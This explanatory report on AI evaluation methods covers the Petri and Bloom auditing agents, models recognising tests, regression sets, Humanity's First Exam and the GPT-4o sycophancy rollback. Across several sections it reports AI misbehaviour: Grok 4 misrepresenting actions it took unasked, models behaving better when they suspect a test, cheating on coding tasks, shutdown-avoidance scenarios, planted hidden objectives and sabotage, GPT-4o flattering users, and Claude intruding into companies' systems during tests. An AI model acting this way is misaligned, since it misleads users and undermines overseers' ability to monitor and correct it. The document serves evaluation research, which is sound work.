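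Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in studies of how a model affects its users. In METR's first trial, developers took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time. A simulated developer could produce a conversation about the same bug, but it wouldn't show how long a person spends checking the code or how much they later misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

### Auditing agents

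#### How Petri and Bloom work

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model fills in the details and talks to the tested model, simulating both the user and any tools. If the tested model searches a company's email, the auditor makes up the emails. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, and people can read the worst cases.

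Testing a new idea this way takes a researcher only minutes. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models ran 181 seed instructions on each tested model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts.

Petri is designed for exploring, while Bloom measures a behaviour that somebody has already chosen. Bloom works in four stages:

| Stage | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Reads the researcher's description and explains how the behaviour might appear |
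| Ideation | Invents scenarios that could bring it out |
| Rollout | Holds the conversations, playing the user and any tools |
| Judgment | Scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared |

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. This share isn't the rate in everyday use, because Bloom invents scenarios meant to produce the behaviour. Petri's absolute scores don't give that rate either, because they depend on a largely arbitrary choice of seed instructions. Both tools are better suited to comparing models. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a newer version that runs Bloom's scenarios through Petri.

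#### How closely the scores match human judgment

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's with 0.75. Opus 4.1's scores matched the human scores most consistently when they were very low or very high, which is helpful because the main result depends on a cutoff.

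The correlation may somewhat overstate the judge's reliability, because the researchers had refined its instructions by studying mistakes that these two models made. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, and about three transcripts per behaviour is too few to show whether the judge is reliable for any one of them. A team that wants to measure flattery, for example, should label a few dozen transcripts about flattery.

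#### Searching for something that researchers have planted

Researchers can test a search method by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the method finds it. In a 2025 exercise, human teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model, and auditing agents later tried the same task.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on planted behaviours. They gave models ten different hidden instructions, kept these from the auditor and the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its normal version. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. In the transcripts, the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

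This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour once someone has named it, but much weaker evidence that an agent can discover an unknown fault, because the researchers told Bloom what to look for. The hidden-objective exercise comes closer to testing this. Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company, and reports that the methods can detect overt sabotage, though a model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test.

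#### Where the ideas come from

People using Petri still have to imagine much of what could go wrong. Anthropic says most of the time spent on seed instructions goes into brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The auditing agent can try many variations on an idea, but it may never come close to finding a problem that nobody has thought of.

Claude's mistake about the moisture sensor, which Beyer noticed while working on a lawsuit, is a good example. Probably nobody would have written a seed instruction for such a specific error in advance. But once Beyer had described the problem, an agent could have tested hundreds of similar cases with other instruments and documents.

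People are also useful after the search. Petri's scores showed that Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. When researchers followed this up by reading the transcripts, they found that Grok 4 would do something without being asked and then misrepresent it when questioned.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that a situation is artificial and behave better than it normally would, which makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a program that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test recognition by a median of 47.3%.

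That figure covers only cases in which the model said it was in a test. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduce this unstated recognition. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the more realistic scenarios made the opportunities easier to overlook. A lower score could therefore mean that a model overlooked an opportunity rather than chose not to act on it.

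Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The judge chose the audit as the real one only 4.6% of the time. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real software projects, tool descriptions and standing instructions.

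The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its coding tasks. Perhaps the model doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test, but the audits were still fairly easy to recognise, so the experiment can't rule out that it would behave differently if it were convinced the work was real.

Some situations look like tests however realistic the details are. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and could try to prevent it. With real software materials alone, the audit's success rate stayed near zero. A more detailed and believable story raised it to 15.0%, and using both brought it to 19.3%.

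Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further by testing a model inside software that people actually use, such as Claude Code or Codex. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops all of Petri. Anthropic handed the tool over so that its results would be independent of any AI company. This was sensible, because Anthropic produced much of the evidence about Petri and Bloom.

#### Does real human use solve the problem?

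Real use removes many of the clues that suggest a test, because nobody has to invent the files, tools or user. But models can still mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, and about 1% of the time the models' output mentioned that they might be in a test. An automated judge comparing pairs of real transcripts tended to pick the harmful ones as fake. The comparison sets contained only 25 to 30 transcripts, many from one researcher's own work, so they represent a small part of real use.

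A human tester who invents a dramatic emergency may give the model the same clues that it is being tested as an auditing agent would. Human testing has an advantage when the task is real. Someone who needs a legal document or a working program will naturally supply the right files, make ordinary mistakes and care about the result. Testing with real tasks is slow and rarely produces extreme situations, so it can't replace audits of behaviour that would be dangerous even if very rare.

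### Which part to give to whom

| Part of the work | Who should do it | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking specific items in a rubric | LLM judge | Experts regrade a random sample |
| Ranking models over many answers | LLM judge | Separate checks for each developer's models |
| Deciding whether one piece of specialist work is good enough | Experts | A second expert, and a third if they disagree |
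| Grading where professional opinion is divided | Experts on both sides | A report of the disagreement as well as the average |
| Repeating a known conversation | Simulated user | Fixed messages, or several models playing the user |
| Finding out whether a model helps people | Real users | A comparison group and measured results |
| Thinking of new failures to look for | People, especially those doing their own work | Notes and full transcripts |
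| Exploring variations on a known problem | Auditing agent | People read the worst transcripts and a random sample of the rest |
| Measuring a named behaviour across models | Auditing agent | Hand-labelled transcripts for that behaviour |
| Seeing how a model behaves when it has little reason to suspect a test | People doing real work | Permission to read the records afterwards |

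## From a tester's finding to a repeatable test and a release decision

When testers report a fault, the developer may fix it in the next version of the model and accidentally bring it back in the one after. To catch this, somebody has to turn the finding into a test that a program can rerun. The people who approve releases have to decide what to do if a version fails the test, or if it passes every test but still worries the people who have used it.

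### Turning one failure into a test

For example, Claude kept reporting the out-of-range readings of 999 from Beyer's moisture sensor as the final readings. The tester should first reproduce this error in a fresh session with the same files, then remove everything the error doesn't depend on. Beyer's files covered several lawsuits, but a single page with a table of dated readings and a note about the sensor's limit might be enough to reproduce it.

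The tester should run the case several times after each cut, because a single correct answer may be luck. If the model still gets the case wrong, the tester has to check that it is making the same error. For example, if the note about the sensor's limit is cut, the model might misread 999 only because the number is no longer explained. Some faults occur only in long conversations, so tests for them have to stay long.

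The next step is to write variants that change details without affecting what the model needs to do to answer correctly. One variant might reorder the rows, and another might replace the sensor with a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms. At least one should detect whether the model has learned a crude shortcut. For example, a sensor with a limit of 2,000 might end with a genuine reading of 999, so a model that rejects every 999 would answer incorrectly.

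The tester then runs each variant many times and reports its failure rate separately. Suppose the model fails 60 of 400 runs, with 100 runs for each of four variants. An overall rate of 15% would be misleading if 55 of the failures came from the page with the reordered rows.

In programming, a regression is a fault that an update introduces or brings back, and a regression set is a collection of tests for such faults. The team runs the set on every new version. The team should keep questions that the current model always gets right, which a benchmark designer would usually drop, to check whether a later version starts getting them wrong.

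The team also needs a rule for deciding whether the failure rate has changed. If the old version failed 20 of 100 runs and the new one fails 12, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. For a serious fault, such as inventing details on an official form, a team might hold back the release after a single failure. Even if no runs fail, the result only sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

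### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind followed a similar process on a much larger scale. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. They started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added questions from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams, and used the resulting 500 trial prompts to identify 23 skills, such as counting objects.

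Kelly and colleagues then wrote new questions for each skill, since a model might already have seen the old ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. They accepted a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and solve, and make a model's failure look absurd.

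The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when only the best of four tries counted. But they passed only 85.8% of question families on average when every try at every question in a family had to be right. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. One of the weaker models passed 18.6%.

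Each family has four questions, each tried four times, which gives 16 answers. If a model had an independent 3% chance of getting each one wrong, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. With a 3% error rate overall, a model would get three or four of the 16 answers wrong in an average failed family. A tester who tried one question from such a family once would usually see a correct answer.

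Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did on text.

#### What selecting known failures does to the scores

These scores don't show how often models get easy questions wrong in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues left out any original question that all five screening models answered correctly on every try. Those may be the great majority of easy questions, so a model that scores 97% on the exam could get far more than 97% of ordinary easy questions right.

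Luck also affects which questions get in. Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to make a mistake, so a question that each model gets wrong only 2% of the time has a 33% chance of qualifying. A model that failed it once in four tries would have a recorded failure rate of 25%. On a retest the rate would probably be close to 2%, and the model would seem to have improved when it hadn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A team that builds a regression set from failures should therefore measure the starting failure rate with new runs, excluding those in which it found the failures.

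The choice of screening models can also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A question that only one company's models answer wrongly could enter the exam only if that company had a model on the panel, so the exam may be slightly harder for models from companies with more models on the panel. EuroExec has a similar problem because it screened its business questions with a Claude model. Kelly and colleagues could check for this by grouping questions by which model's mistake qualified them and reporting scores for each group.

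The selection matters much less when a developer uses the exam as a regression set, because the developer then wants to know whether a new version does better or worse than the last one on the same questions, not how common the failures are.

### When to retire a question

Once a developer trains a model on a question, a correct answer is little evidence that the model has the underlying skill. Kelly and colleagues published about 20% of their questions and kept the rest private. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones are probably in its training data, and evaluators should replace them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week competition that may supply new questions, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong.

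A developer that fixes a fault by training on examples of it should keep some variants out of the training data. In the sensor case, it could train on half of the instruments and test on the other half. If the model improves only on the half it was trained on, it has probably memorised the examples.

Outside evaluators normally have to send their private questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can see them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments, which could let an evaluator test a private model without showing its developer the questions.

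A high score alone is a poor reason to retire a test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that researchers tend to abandon a benchmark when models reach 90% to 95%, assuming that the remaining errors come from faulty questions. To check this, they gave several models questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong.

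Many of the questions were faulty. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, correcting or removing the faulty questions reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. But the remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Researchers who had abandoned these benchmarks would have missed this fault. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not have it.

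### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A regression set covers only faults that somebody has already described. Testers may feel that something is wrong with a new version without being able to say what, even though all its scores look good. OpenAI faced this situation in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

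#### What OpenAI changed and checked

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

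| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
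| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

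OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague warning. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. If people tend to reward flattery, the training would make the model more flattering, and this would look like an improvement in the trial. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later.

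#### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users.

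#### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

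Neither account shows how OpenAI has applied these commitments since. The value of the first depends on whether managers will delay a popular update because a few colleagues dislike it.

Testers can make that decision easier by turning their unease into a test. They could have given the old and new versions the same weak business plan, presented either as the user's own or as a stranger's. If the new version responded much more favorably when the plan was the user's own, and the old version didn't, OpenAI would have had a number to weigh against the results of the user trial. The test would take perhaps a day, but someone would first have to suspect that the model seemed "off" because it was flattering users.

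### How often testers' unease is a false alarm

The GPT-4o update is well known because it went wrong. Testers may also have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out fine, and nobody would write about those. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had raised similar concerns before, and no AI company appears to have published such a record.

The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common during development and can be very hard to diagnose, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". It estimates that OpenAI's checks produce hundreds of signals. With that many, some will look bad by chance. If 200 independent checks each have a 1% false-alarm rate, 87% of good models will trigger at least one false alarm.

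A warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of the faulty updates and 27 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of their 35 warnings would be right. Cancelling all 35 updates would be wasteful, but spending a few days investigating each would probably be worthwhile for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A company would need real numbers to decide how long a warning should delay a release.

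A company could collect testers' forecasts with little effort. Before each release, every tester would write down the probability that the company will have to reverse or correct the model's behaviour within a month, and what they expect the problem to be. Managers could later see whose warnings tend to be right. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the record would grow slowly unless testers also made forecasts for smaller changes.

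Cancelled updates are harder to score, because nobody finds out what would have happened. The team could still write a test for the suspected fault and run it on both versions. A clear difference would suggest that the tester had noticed something real, but it wouldn't show how much harm the fault would have done.

### Judgments that rest on evidence the public can't see

OpenAI's managers could at least question their testers and read the same transcripts. The public often can't do either when outside experts judge a company's models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in one part that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, goals or behaviour that the developers didn't intend). METR reviewed that part in October.

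Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were much less confident in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

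Outsiders can't check this last judgement. They know that the hidden examples made the reviewers more worried, but not whether a second expert would have reacted the same way. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they wouldn't have known if Anthropic had left worse examples out of that too.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions. Anthropic let such critical conclusions through, which is some evidence that the reviewers could write freely, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it.

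A larger METR assessment in November, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, depended even more on hidden evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. They would have better reason to trust those conclusions if a second, independent group of experts assessed the same evidence.

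### What to report

Testers should report what they looked for and didn't find, but these reports are easy to get wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company discovered in August while gathering material for METR.

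Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but because Anthropic described its method, readers can see that the scan could still have missed an incident that left none of the signs it checked for.

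Missing data need the same care. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted one unanswered survey question as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

Conflicts of interest can be personal as well as financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to oversee Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Such ties don't prove that a judgement is wrong, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports. But readers need to know about these ties, especially when they can't see the evidence behind a judgement.

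For an imaginary study of the sensor error, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | One dated version of the model, with default settings and no web search. All runs took place in the same week |
| Hours | 30 hours of sessions, 12 of them spent on testing, plus 400 automated runs |
| Testers | A building surveyor and a lawyer. The lawyer labelled 100 answers without seeing the surveyor's labels |
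| Interventions | The surveyor corrected the model twice in the first session. Nobody intervened in the automated runs |
| Transcripts | The testers published 392 of the 400 automated runs. They withheld eight at a client's request, two of which contain the error |
| Negative results | The model made no errors in 100 runs with the bathroom scale. Nobody tested photographs of instruments |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer provided free access and read a draft. It asked for one correction, to a date |
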